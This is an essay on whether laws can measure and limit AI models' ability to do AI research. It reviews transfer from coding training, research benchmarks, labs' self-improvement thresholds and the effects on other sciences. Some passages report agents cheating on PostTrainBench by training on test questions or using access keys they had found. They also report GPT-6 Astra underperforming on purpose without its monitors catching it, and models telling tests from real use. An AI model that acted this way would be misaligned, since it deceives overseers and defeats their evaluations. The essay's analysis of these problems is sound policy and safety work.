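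The model that training starts from probably matters too. Huan, Yin and their colleagues used base models, which have many skills that post-training can bring out. Hu and colleagues chose models that could already follow instructions before the training, so most of the easy gains had already been made. A frontier lab that adds more mathematics training to a finished product is closer to Hu's case and should probably expect less transfer. None of these researchers reported asking a model trained on mathematics to train another model. The results support the claim that training on mathematics helps models write short programs, at least for small models, but whether that improvement carries over to AI research is untested.

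### What else improves when a model practises coding

The effect of coding on machine learning is better documented. *MLExpert* (Du, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trained a model in stages and tested it after each one on MLE-Bench Lite, a set of 22 past competitions from Kaggle, where people compete to build the best predictive model. The benchmark awards medals by the standards of the original contests. The starting model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, won medals 37.9% of the time. Training on examples of general coding and tool use raised this to 47.0%. Examples of machine learning work then raised it to 62.1%, and reinforcement learning on machine learning tasks to 72.7%.

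General coding therefore accounted for about a quarter of the total gain, or two extra medals in 22 competitions. The model was already a good programmer, so the test does not show how much its earlier coding skill contributed. Du and colleagues also didn't try the later stages without the first, so we don't know whether the first stage made the later training more effective or was unnecessary. *Frontis-MA1* (2026) describes a project that trained the same starting model on machine learning programs. The model's medal rate rose from 39.4% to 60.6% in the project's own test setup.

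In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) studied what a much larger model learns from coding. They work at Surge AI, a company that sells training data, and trained Kimi K2.7 Code with reinforcement learning on 1,700 coding tasks. The reward was the share of requested checks that the finished program passed, or zero if the model broke anything that had worked before.

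The model improved on all six outside benchmarks, by between 4.7 and 20 percentage points. The largest gain was on SWE-Marathon, a set of very long projects that includes some machine learning engineering, where it completed five of 20 tasks, up from one. Mehta and colleagues do not give a separate score for machine learning. They compared the model's work before and after training and found that the main change was in how it worked. After training, it kept track of every requirement, tested what the user had asked for instead of what it had happened to build, and looked for independent ways to check its answers. In one task, it had to write a decompressor with no reference program to compare it with, so it first wrote a compressor to produce test files.

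A researcher needs the same habits, so this training may well improve research too. But a model can also learn these habits outside coding. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026) reports that a model became better at software engineering after training on office work that included no software tasks. Mehta and colleagues report that their group's earlier office training raised the score on SWE-Bench Pro from 20.5% to 26.3%. A law that counted gains in coding could therefore apply to a company that had only tried to build a better office assistant.

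| Training | Starting model | Test | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics (Huan and colleagues) | Qwen3-14B-Base | LiveCodeBench | 29.7% | 40.6% |
| Mathematics (Yin and colleagues) | Qwen3-4B-Base | HumanEval | 58.5% | 82.9% |
| Chat (Yin and colleagues) | Qwen3-4B-Base | HumanEval | 58.5% | 82.3% |
| Coding (Mehta and colleagues) | Kimi K2.7 Code | SWE-Marathon | 5.0% | 25.0% |
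| General coding and tool use (Du and colleagues) | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | MLE-Bench Lite | 37.9% | 47.0% |
| Machine learning, after the coding stage (Du and colleagues) | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | MLE-Bench Lite | 47.0% | 72.7% |
| Machine learning (*Frontis-MA1*) | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | MLE-Bench Lite | 39.4% | 60.6% |

### Where coding skill runs out

An agent that can win a Kaggle medal can't necessarily invent a better training method. Lyu and colleagues built MLS-Bench to distinguish the two abilities. Each of its 140 tasks lets an agent change one part of a machine learning system, such as the optimiser, and locks the rest. The agent can't raise its score by making the model bigger, and its method has to work in at least three settings. The agents tested, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were better at tuning than at inventing methods and fell well short of reliably beating human designs.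 More attempts, compute or background material did not solve the problem.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and further credit for experiments. The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering without help. They proposed ideas close to those of the papers' human authors, but rejected them after trying them on small or artificial datasets. The human authors reviewed the results as they would a conference submission and scored them two and one out of six, both clear rejections. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way when it was given one of the projects.

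Two papers are a small sample, the reviewers knew that an AI had done the work, and stronger models have since come out. Still, the agents coded well enough to finish both projects, so better coding alone would probably not have made them succeed. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) describes a similar weakness in Claude Code, which repeatedly presented a cosine learning-rate schedule, a standard way of adjusting how fast a model learns, as a creative breakthrough.

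### Rewritten programs and proved theorems

During 2026, engineers used AI agents to rewrite very large programs, and AI systems solved famous open problems in mathematics. Both achievements are far more impressive than a benchmark score, but they don't by themselves prove that AI can do AI research.

A rewrite of an existing program shows that agents can keep a huge body of code consistent over a long project. AI labs need this skill when they move to a new kind of chip or replace an old training system, so a rewrite is good evidence of skill at research engineering. But the old program defines what the new one should do, and an agent can run both on the same input and compare the outputs as often as needed. A researcher with an idea for a new network design has no old version to copy. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) similarly argues that a high score on ordinary software tests does not show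 that a model is ready to write research code, which often has to implement an algorithm that nobody has fully specified.

A rewrite would also hide the weaknesses that Kirgis and colleagues observed. Their agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half their model budget unspent. An agent with a fixed target and a long list of failing tests has much less opportunity to stop early or settle for an easier question.

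The proofs are stronger evidence of originality. The AI had no existing solution to copy, so it must have found an argument that generations of mathematicians had missed. This makes it hard to argue that AI can only recombine known methods. The same systems might well settle a question in AI research if it could be reduced to a precise mathematical statement.

Few questions in AI research resemble the famous problems in mathematics. Mathematicians had already stated those problems and agreed that they were important, and a proof is either valid or not, whatever the size of the computer. An AI researcher often has to work out what to ask, and the answer may change when the model gets bigger. METR's review of public records did not show optimisations speeding up along with mathematical results, as it should have if mathematical skill carried over easily to AI research. But the review could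 not cover the labs' secret work, and it ended in August, too early to capture the effect of the newest models.

A better test would repeat the MLExpert study with mathematics instead of general coding as the first stage. Lawmakers now have very little reason to count gains in mathematics as gains in AI research ability, but they would have one if the medal rate again rose by nine points.

### The choice for a rule-maker

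If gains in coding count as gains in AI research ability, a ban would cover most commercial model development. Developers deliberately improve coding in nearly every new general model, and the experiments with chat and office work suggest that they would often improve it by accident. If coding gains don't count, labs could keep building models that write more of the labs' experiments, pipelines and kernels. Coding takes up a large share of research time, so the ban would still allow the best-supported route to faster AI research.

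A ban could count only gains on machine learning tasks. It would then allow a model to become better at writing websites or proving theorems, as long as its machine learning score stayed the same. But lawmakers would have to decide whether the rule applied to what a developer trained the model on or to what the model could do afterwards. A rule about training would not cover the general coding stage in the MLExpert study, even though that stage raised the medal rate by nine points. A rule about results would cover it, but a company selling an ordinary coding assistant would then have to test for machine learning skill after every update, and might have to withdraw the product if that skill had improved as a side effect.

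Machine learning is also an ordinary commercial and scientific skill. One MLE-Bench Lite competition involves identifying birds from sound recordings. Du and colleagues also tested their model on ten problems from natural science papers. After training, it clearly beat the published result on five of them, up from none before. A ban on gains in machine learning would have forbidden that improvement too. The competitions are also only a rough guide to frontier research, since each ran for at most 12 hours on a single chip.

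A limit on the model can also fail to cover the software that engineers build around it. The *Frontis-MA1* project raised its trained model's medal rate from 60.6% to 71.2% by giving the model a better search program, without changing its weights.

Another compromise is to count coding gains only above a set level. Existing products could stay on the market, and small companies could keep improving weaker models. But it is hard to choose a level that stays meaningful as the tests change. Before its extra training, Kimi K2.7 Code passed 67.4% of the tasks in version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench, a test of difficult command-line work, but only 1.4% of those in version 3. A limit of 50% would have banned the model under version 2.1 and allowed it under version 3. The benchmark's maintainers released version 3 at the end of July 2026 and version 4 four weeks later, removing eight tasks and correcting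 19. A law could keep up with such changes only if it let an agency choose the tests.

Users could also push a permitted model over the limit. Mehta and colleagues raised Kimi's score on version 2.1 to 82.0% by training a small set of extra weights on 64 chips. Kimi's weights are public, so its developer could not have prevented this. A limit on general coding might also miss a specialized model. MLExpert, with 35 billion parameters, won medals as often as GPT-5.5 in the same test setup because its training concentrated on machine learning.

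Anthropic tried to restrict certain requests instead. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added safeguards that made the model less effective at helping with frontier AI development, such as building pre-training pipelines or designing AI chips. It expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Users would not have known when the safeguards were active, and Anthropic withdrew the policy after researchers objected, as Willison reports. If the estimate was right, a restriction on requests could leave almost all commercial coding unaffected. But it would not reduce the model's ability, and Anthropic's version did not apply to its own researchers. The AI developer Jeremy Howard pointed out that the leading lab could therefore keep using its best model to advance frontier AI.

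The most defensible way to limit ability is probably to measure how much a new model speeds up a fixed set of AI research tasks, and to ignore its scores in coding and mathematics. METR's comparison of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5 is a small example. Lawmakers could then set a permitted speed-up, which the Sanders–Casar bill's phrase "greatly accelerate" leaves undefined. A gain in mathematics would count only if it helped with the research tasks, so nobody would have to decide in advance whether such gains transfer to AI research. The limit would mainly burden coding products, because a frontier coding model that exceeded the permitted speed-up would be illegal even if every customer wanted it for unrelated work such as payroll software.

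## Can AI research ability be measured apart from general capability?

A limit on AI research ability needs a test that shows when a model has exceeded it. Researchers have built many tests of machine learning research, and the leading companies use some of them to decide what safeguards a new model needs. Scores on these tests are rising, but scores on almost every other AI test are rising too, so it is hard to tell how much of the rise is specific to research.

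### The early tests

RE-Bench, which METR published in 2024, consists of seven research-engineering problems, such as making a kernel run faster. A program scores each solution. Kirgis and colleagues note that METR designed the problems to compare agents with human experts under time limits. With two hours each, the best agents of 2024 scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored about twice as high as the agents. A legal threshold based on such a test would therefore have to specify how much time the model gets.

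OpenAI's MLE-bench, also from 2024, uses 75 past Kaggle competitions. The best agent at the time won a medal in about 17% of them. By late 2026, MLExpert was winning medals 72.7% of the time on the smaller Lite version.

PaperBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, asks an agent to reproduce the results of a published machine learning paper without access to the paper's code. A language model grades the attempt against a long list of small requirements. The best agent averaged 21%, while people with machine learning PhDs reached about 41% in 48 hours on a few of the papers. PaperBench is harder than the reproduction task that Anthropic says its models now complete almost every time, because those models start with the paper's code and data.

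### Their successors

PostTrainBench is probably the most relevant of the newer tests, because every frontier model goes through post-training. An agent gets a base model, a target test and ten hours on one H100, a common training chip. It has to find data and choose a training method to raise the model's score. *PostTrainBench* (2026) reports that the best agent reached 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the versions that the models' own developers post-trained. Those developers had far more time and compute, so the gap doesn't show that agents accomplish less per hour. In one narrow case, GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to call software functions better than the official version does.

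AIRS-Bench covers more of the research process. Its 20 tasks come from leading papers, according to *AI Research Preference Models* (2026). The agent gets training data and 24 hours on one H200 chip, but no starting code. A score of 0 matches the worst result by any agent, and a score of 1 matches the best published result. The scale is logarithmic in the distance from a perfect answer. If the worst agent got every question wrong and the best published method gets 99% right, an agent that gets 90% right scores 0.5, because cutting the error rate from 100% to 10% counts as much as cutting it from 10% to 1%.

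Other tests cover particular kinds of work. *FML-bench* (2026) has 18 tasks in ten areas of machine learning, including robustness, privacy and causality. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) lists InferenceBench, which covers running finished models efficiently, and AutoLab, which consists of long optimisation projects in research and engineering.

AI companies run some of the most realistic tests internally. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one that uses 41 bugs from OpenAI's own experiments, each of which took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05%, which corresponds to 32 of the 41. In another test, the model writes kernels for OpenAI's chips. In a third, the model gets one H100 and a script that trains a small language model, and is scored on the share of training time it saves.

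| Test | Work | Limit | Comparison | Reported result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench | Seven research-engineering problems | 2 to 32 hours | Human experts | Agents ahead at 2 hours, experts at 32 (2024) |
| PaperBench | Reproducing papers without their code | 48 hours for the people | About 41% for people, on a few papers | 21% (2025) |
| PostTrainBench | Post-training a small base model | 10 hours, one H100 | 51.1% for official versions | 23.2% (March 2026) |
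| OpenAI research debugging | 41 bugs from real experiments | | Hours to days for researchers | 78.05% (September 2026) |

### Tests wear out

A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them. OpenAI moved away from one of its older tests, Monorepo-Bench, as it became saturated, and from another, OPQA, after finding that some of its problems were unsolvable under test conditions. It also rebuilt MLE-bench, replacing tasks that had become too easy or uninformative. The revised version has 72 problems, some from 2025 and 2026. OpenAI says this version is more informative than the original but closer to saturation.

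The scoring rule can also hide progress. In OpenAI's training-speed test, a model that cuts the starting script's training time to a quarter scores 75%. Cutting it to an eighth scores 87.5%, and to a sixteenth about 94%, so each doubling of speed adds half as many points as the last. The best human solution scores 72.38%, which is a speedup of about 3.6 times. A law that set its limit in points could treat a large gain near the top of the scale as a small one.

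OpenAI's shorter version of PostTrainBench gives agents five hours instead of ten and measures how much of the gap they close between a base model and its official post-trained version, up to a maximum score of 1. If the base model scores 20 and the official version scores 60, an agent that reaches 40 gets 0.5, while agents that reach 60 and 90 both get 1. The test therefore can't measure improvement beyond the official version's level, which is about where a regulator would start to worry.

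### How companies set thresholds

OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* lists AI self-improvement among the risks the company tracks. A model reaches the High level if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. It reaches the Critical level if it is an agent that is a superhuman research scientist, or if it brings about a full generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI can't deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a Critical model also needs safeguards during development.

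No test directly measures "a mid-career engineer", so OpenAI uses its tests as indicators. GPT-6 Astra's debugging score was below the level that OpenAI takes as a sign of High capability. About two and a half months after releasing that model, OpenAI launched two more and rated GPT-6.2 Astra, but not GPT-6.2 Sol, High for self-improvement, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the tests it used for that rating from those it ran only for information.

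The rating is hard to check from outside. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a forum post, says that self-improvement was the only tracked risk in the GPT-5.5 system card with no external evaluators. Outside organisations had tested the model's biological and cyber capabilities. The post also criticises OpenAI for never defining "superhuman research-scientist", though models are already superhuman at some narrow tasks. Both problems would matter more if the threshold had legal force. The definitions may also change, since OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework in August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

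According to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), Anthropic's policy as of March 2026 set its threshold at two years' worth of AI progress in one year, based on the average rate from 2018 to 2024. Test scores are only indirect evidence of that pace. Anthropic has to estimate how fast its research is going and how fast it would go without AI, which is why it surveys its staff and gave METR access to internal data in October.

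The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has one level for each kind of evidence. A model reaches the first if people have used it to make AI progress substantially faster than in the past. It reaches the second if it could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly the same cost. The company uses early-warning tests to flag a model before it reaches these levels. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* notes that the framework recommends strong security for models that could significantly accelerate AI development.

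None of the three companies adjusts for general capability when deciding whether a model has crossed its threshold. A model that became better at everything would cross these thresholds just as a model specialised in AI research would. This makes sense for a company worried about the consequences, but it means the thresholds provide no evidence that research ability is separate from general capability.

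### How far scores rise together

Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (Ilić, 2023) analysed two public leaderboards, one covering 1,232 models, and found that a single factor accounted for 85% of the variance in scores. *Observational Scaling Laws* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) found that one dimension explained nearly 80% of the variation among dozens of open models.

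These figures probably don't apply exactly to AI research. The models were much weaker than today's, and the tests were mostly short questions about language, knowledge and mathematics. In 2025 Epoch AI looked at newer tests and again found one dominant dimension, but also a smaller second one. Some models, notably Anthropic's, were better at agentic tasks than their overall level suggested, and worse at tasks involving images. AI research is agentic work, so ability at it might correlate with general capability somewhat less than the older results imply.

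Kanchwala (2026), in *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, reports an explanation for the common factor from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Pachocki thinks modern AI mostly draws on a single process, which is training a very large model to predict data. Prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then bring out what the model can already do. OpenAI tracks this process with log-perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text and code it has not seen. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Below 0.8, OpenAI saw major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics, and a model at about 0.76 began answering long-open mathematical questions.

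If Pachocki is right, a developer that improves its predictor will improve research ability along with most other skills, whether it means to or not. But in the same history, skills did not all appear at once. Pachocki says it was not obvious in advance that these abilities would appear at those scores, and expects more to appear between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. A general score can therefore help people predict that new abilities will appear, but not whether research will be among them.

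### The leftover score

One way to look for a specific research ability is to predict each model's research score from its general score and examine the difference between the actual and predicted scores. In a hypothetical example, a regulator has both scores for many models, each rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the correlation between them is 0.9, the best straight-line prediction of a model's research score is 0.9 times its general score. General capability then explains 0.9² = 81% of the variance in research scores, leaving 19% unexplained.

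A model that scores 1.0 on the general index and 1.5 on research has a predicted research score of 0.9, so its leftover is 0.6. The standard deviation of the leftovers is √0.19, or about 0.44, so this model is about 1.4 standard deviations above its predicted score. That is good but not extraordinary, since about one model in twelve will do at least as well if the leftovers follow a normal distribution.

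Part of the 19% is also chance, because an agent that repeats a test rarely gets the same score. If chance accounts for 10% of the variance in research scores, only 9% is left for lasting differences between models, and if it accounts for all 19%, none is left.

A law would have to limit the research score itself, because a high leftover is not what makes a model dangerous. A model that scores 3.0 on the general index and 2.7 on research has a leftover of zero, but it is a much better AI researcher than the one that scored 1.5. A law that limited only the leftover would let research ability grow indefinitely, as long as everything else grew with it.

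The leftover can be used to work out what such a limit would require of developers. Suppose the law capped research scores at 1.0 and a company wanted to sell a model with a general score of 3.0. The model's predicted research score would be 2.7, so the company would need a leftover of −1.7, almost four standard deviations below the prediction. No model that followed the usual pattern would come close. However, the pattern comes from companies that wanted their models to be good at everything, including research, so the high correlation doesn't show that a company trying to keep research ability below general capability would fail.

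### What could spoil the measure

There are few frontier models to compare. With ten models and an observed correlation of 0.9 between AI research ability and general capability, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.62 to 0.98, so the share of variance in research ability that general capability doesn't explain could be anywhere from 5% to 61%. Even this range is too narrow, because it treats the models as independent when many of them come from the same few companies and share data and methods.

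The correlation also depends on which models the regulator includes. In the invented example, the models range from weak to very strong. In a narrower group, whose general scores vary only 0.3 times as much, the same underlying relationship would produce a correlation of about 0.53. With correct arithmetic, a company could use the narrower group to argue that research ability is nearly independent of general capability, and a critic could use the full range to argue that it is nearly the same thing.

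A general capability index that includes coding or research tasks will correlate with a research test partly because the two contain some of the same work, so a regulator would need an index that leaves research tasks out. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on OpenAI's November system card, devotes a section to an "OpenAI Epoch Capabilities Index", which suggests that OpenAI now has a general index of its own.

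Leaked answers are a familiar problem. People have discussed many Kaggle competitions in public for years, so the winning solutions may be in a model's pre-training data. Agents can also cheat during the test. On PostTrainBench, some agents trained on the test questions, downloaded a finished model instead of training one, or used access keys they had found to generate data without permission. OpenAI uses a language model to check for such cheating and gives a score of zero when it finds any, though the language model can make mistakes.

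Practice on similar tasks is harder to classify. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes building many post-training tasks and collecting agents' attempts at them so that a model can learn the skill. The model might become much better at post-training, or it might mainly learn how this kind of test works. A fair check would use problems that look different from the training tasks, such as a bug in a real experiment.

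Scores also depend on the software around the model. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* lists several systems that improved results on PostTrainBench by adding structure to the agent's work. One keeps a tree of different attempts at preparing data and stores what it learned from each. Another divides the job into explicit steps for planning, training, evaluation and record-keeping. But when *FML-bench* compared six agent designs, the more complicated strategies did not reliably do better. Good final results were associated with how quickly an agent improved early on, how far it moved from the starting method, and how consistently it kept going in one direction.

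Differences between agents can also be too small to trust. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) reports that an agent called AIDE-human outscored all six agents it was compared with on FML-bench, but the gaps between the leaders were small relative to the variation between repeated runs. The debugging test is imprecise too. If its 41 bugs are a random sample of the bugs at OpenAI, a score of 78% has a margin of error of about plus or minus 13 points, so a company that scores just under a legal limit of 80% could well have a true rate above it.

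Companies currently want their models to do well on most of these tests, but under a limit on research ability they would want low scores. A developer could train a model to fail the official tasks without making it worse at similar work. The regulator would have to keep its tests secret and change them often, which would make scores from different years harder to compare.

A model might also underperform on purpose. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could do this without being caught by the systems that monitor its reasoning. OpenAI was pushing the model to evade those systems, so the finding doesn't show how the model normally behaves. But Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. The best safeguard may be to compare test results with the model's ordinary work. If a model fails to fix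 bugs in the test but fixes similar ones for the lab's staff every day, its test score is probably too low.

The largest omission from these tests is research taste, the ability to decide what is worth studying, because nearly all of them supply the question and a way to score the answer. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* adds that existing tests mostly measure progress on one problem at a time, and instead examines whether agents carry lessons from one task to the next. OpenAI acknowledges that a high score on its training-speed test, which uses a small model on one chip, doesn't show that an agent could plan and run a frontier training run. The study by Kirgis and colleagues comes closer to testing taste, but it relies on expert reviewers, who are too scarce to grade every new model.

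### Testing the model or timing the lab

A regulator could instead measure how fast a lab's research progresses. This would capture research taste, better software, extra copies of the model and any other source of speed, including ones nobody thought to test. It would also be harder to fake, because a lab that had doubled its pace would eventually produce better models.

It is hard to work out how much of the speed of research comes from AI. OpenAI's log-perplexity fell much faster in 2026 than before. Pachocki attributes this mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly to automation. A regulator couldn't have known that from the curve alone. Tripling a lab's compute would by itself speed up research by about 64%, according to a rough formula that Kwa cites.

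Measuring pace also takes time. To meet OpenAI's second definition of Critical, a lab would have to produce improvements five times as fast as in 2024 for several months. If each generation then took four weeks, the lab would have built three new generations in the first three months, before anyone could confirm that the first had met the definition. A test can give a result in days, before the lab starts using the model.

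The two kinds of evidence are most useful together. METR's comparison of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5 partly combines them by measuring how much faster people worked with the better model. If test scores had predicted changes in a lab's pace for several earlier models, a regulator could reasonably use the next model's score to decide whether the lab may use that model. If not, the test would need replacing. Checking this requires detailed lab records of staff numbers, compute and test results, which are mostly secret.

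### Proposals for official measurement

OpenAI published the most detailed proposal for government measurement, *A blueprint for a federal framework*, in June 2026. It would strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests frontier models. CAISI would work with developers, academics, security agencies and other countries to produce methods, benchmarks and indicators for recursive self-improvement. Developers would share their own measurements, and CAISI-certified assessors would periodically check them.

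The blueprint would also require the most capable models to go through a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Testing research ability at release comes rather late, because a lab can use a model to build its successor as soon as the model works. OpenAI partly recognises this, since the periodic assessments would cover highly capable models that companies use internally, as well as progress towards self-improvement.

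Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, objects that the plan depends on a measure that doesn't exist. The evaluations, transparency reports, thresholds and audits all require it, so nobody could enforce the companies' duties until CAISI finished developing it. Khan also warns that "whoever defines the RSI benchmark defines what counts as dangerous", and under the plan the companies would help develop the methods and supply the data.

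The second objection is the stronger one. A law could require labs to report test results, staff numbers and compute use before anyone agreed on how to combine them, and those reports would help CAISI build the measure. But many choices that determine a score, such as the time limit, the software around the model and the comparison group, look like technical details. A company that helped make those choices could move its own models below a threshold without a change in the law. Khan recommends that CAISI publish its methods, have outsiders validate them and keep the final say. Khan also suggests the government could test models itself, since there are only about five frontier developers. A draft House bill implies a budget of about $100 million a year for CAISI, and Khan expects hiring experts to be a bigger constraint than paying for test compute.

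The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* aims to identify thresholds at which governments or companies should act, and ways to monitor systems and escalate concerns. Its premise is that there is no consensus on which signals should trigger closer monitoring, coordinated action or a pause. In September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common international measurements, which would at least let governments compare labs in different countries.

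Pachocki's November proposal would largely avoid the problem of isolating research ability. Developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Measuring perplexity takes little compute, and the result would probably be hard for a model to fake, because training continually pushes the model to predict better. Companies would still have to agree on a common set of secret text and code, since scores on different data aren't comparable.

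A limit on perplexity would restrict general capability, including its ordinary uses, rather than research ability. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, similarly calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A perplexity limit could also miss large gains in research ability from post-training. MLExpert's medal rate nearly doubled with no new pre-training, and a limit on the starting model's perplexity would have applied equally to both versions.

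## Can AI stay useful to other sciences if its AI research ability is limited?

Unlike a limit on perplexity, a ban aimed only at AI research ability is meant to stop AI from getting better at building AI while letting doctors, chemists and physicists go on using and improving it. Many opponents of superintelligence want something like this. Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, a chapter of an essay by Anthony Aguirre, proposes blocking the development of superintelligence while building many other forms of AI. The essay calls the acceptable kind "Tool AI" and counts narrow, controllable systems such as AlphaGo among the least problematic. In the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt asks for "specific AI tools that can help cure diseases".

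Whether AI could stay useful to other sciences under a ban depends on the kind of AI a scientist uses. Some scientific models cannot do AI research at all, while general assistants use many of the same skills for AI research and for other sciences. In some fields, much of the research now consists of training models.

### Models that only do science

A structure predictor such as ESMFold takes a protein's sequence of amino acids and returns the three-dimensional coordinates of the folded chain. It cannot read a paper, write a program or suggest an experiment. However accurate its predictions became, it could not attempt any task in RE-Bench or PostTrainBench, so a limit on AI research ability would not restrict it.

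Specialised models do best when an answer must have a strict form. *S1-Omni* (2026) describes a scientific model that outperformed general-purpose models overall on tasks such as predicting structures and numerical properties. The paper attributes part of this advantage to output formats built for molecular graphs, three-dimensional coordinates and calibrated numbers, all of which a general model has to write out as text.

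Specialised models are much weaker where data are scarce. *Protein Design with Agent Rosetta* (2026) connected a general language model to Rosetta, a long-established program for modelling molecules. The language model wrote instructions for Rosetta, read the results and corrected its own errors. It matched ProteinMPNN and BoltzGen, two leading specialised design models, on designs using standard amino acids. It outperformed human experts on designs using non-standard amino acids, for which there are too few examples to train a purely data-driven model. Biologists would lose this help with non-standard amino acids if a ban left them with only specialised models. But the agent never had to train a model, so a general model with little AI research ability might have done the same work.

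### How Claude attacked HAWK

The best-documented test of a general assistant in 2026 comes from cryptography. HAWK is a digital signature scheme (a method of proving who sent a message) designed to withstand quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview found a much faster attack in about 60 hours, at a usage cost of roughly $100,000.

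HAWK relies on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. van Gent and Pulles (2025), in *HAWK*, had introduced a way to attack it using automorphisms, which are symmetries that map a lattice onto itself. The attack required finding a suitable symmetry efficiently, and nobody knew whether this was possible for HAWK's lattice until Claude found one. For the smallest version of HAWK, this cut the expected number of operations needed to recover a key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys remain impractical to break, and no deployed system used HAWK.

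Claude first reviewed the literature, then worked through the mathematics and ran computational experiments. Several copies of Claude worked at once. One dismissed the key idea as infeasible, but another found a way to use it, and they exchanged messages until they agreed that the attack worked. Claude then wrote a program to check the whole attack. The person in charge knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice on project management, such as how to keep track of ideas.

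Nearly every step of the HAWK project has a counterpart in AI research. An agent looking for a better optimiser also has to read earlier work, form a hypothesis, write code, run experiments and decide which failures to retry. But the project did not require knowing how to train a neural network, or the judgement to predict whether results from a small training run will hold at a larger scale.

A model that lacked only those two things could therefore probably have found the attack, but one whose developer had weakened its planning, coding or persistence probably could not have. Nobody has tested either version. A law that set a maximum level of AI research ability might make this distinction irrelevant. Mythos Preview, the model that attacked HAWK, also sped up Anthropic's small training script about 52-fold, so a regulator that banned it for the speedup would also have removed its ability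 to find the attack.

An older, permitted model would have been a poor substitute. According to Anthropic, language models went from failing at the most basic cryptanalysis to finding flaws that experts had missed in one year. But *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a cryptographer's blog post, points out that the attack used no fundamentally new mathematics and mainly applied known tools more thoroughly. Since van Gent and Pulles had already pointed towards the weakness, people might have found it themselves, though perhaps only after HAWK had become a standard.

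Anthropic's other main result shows how easily a scientific project can turn into work on AI. A researcher asked Claude to improve attacks on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Claude at first declined because it considered the task impossible. When the researcher complained that models give up too early, Claude rewrote the software that directed its own agents to make them search for new ideas. It later found an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. A rule against AI improving AI might cover that rewrite, even though the aim was cryptography and no weights changed.

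### How much science depends on general capability

If a limit on AI research ability also lowered general capability, the cost to science would depend on how much scientists need general models. In most recent comparisons, general models do better than specialised ones at answering questions and reasoning. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) tested models on questions that combine images of experimental evidence with details of the experiment. The 24 general models averaged 37.3%, and the four science-specialised models averaged 25.0%. Intern-S2 Preview-397B, the best known of the newer specialised models tested, scored 29.0% and beat several mid-tier general models.

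*SciTrust 2.0* (2025) found a similar pattern, with a larger gap in logical reasoning than in scientific knowledge. This suggests that extra scientific training teaches models facts more easily than it teaches them to reason with those facts. *Rethinking Domain Specialization for Open-Ended Scientific Reasoning in Astronomy Language Models* (2026) used Olympiad-style astronomy problems and found that strong general models were hard to outperform, and that the value of specialisation depended on the model and the task.

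*Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (Radha, Meyerhofer et al., 2026) compared general models with Prospero, a model that Los Alamos National Laboratory and NVIDIA specialised for fusion research. Frontier general models scored highest overall but still made critical physics errors, particularly in calculations, so they were not reliable enough to use without an expert.

By contrast, *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey of reasoning models in science, reports that small specialised models often outperform huge general ones in the studies it covers. Its explanation is that a general model uses much of its capacity for web text, many languages and casual conversation, while a specialised model can devote its capacity to one field's vocabulary and notation and can check its reasoning against known facts.

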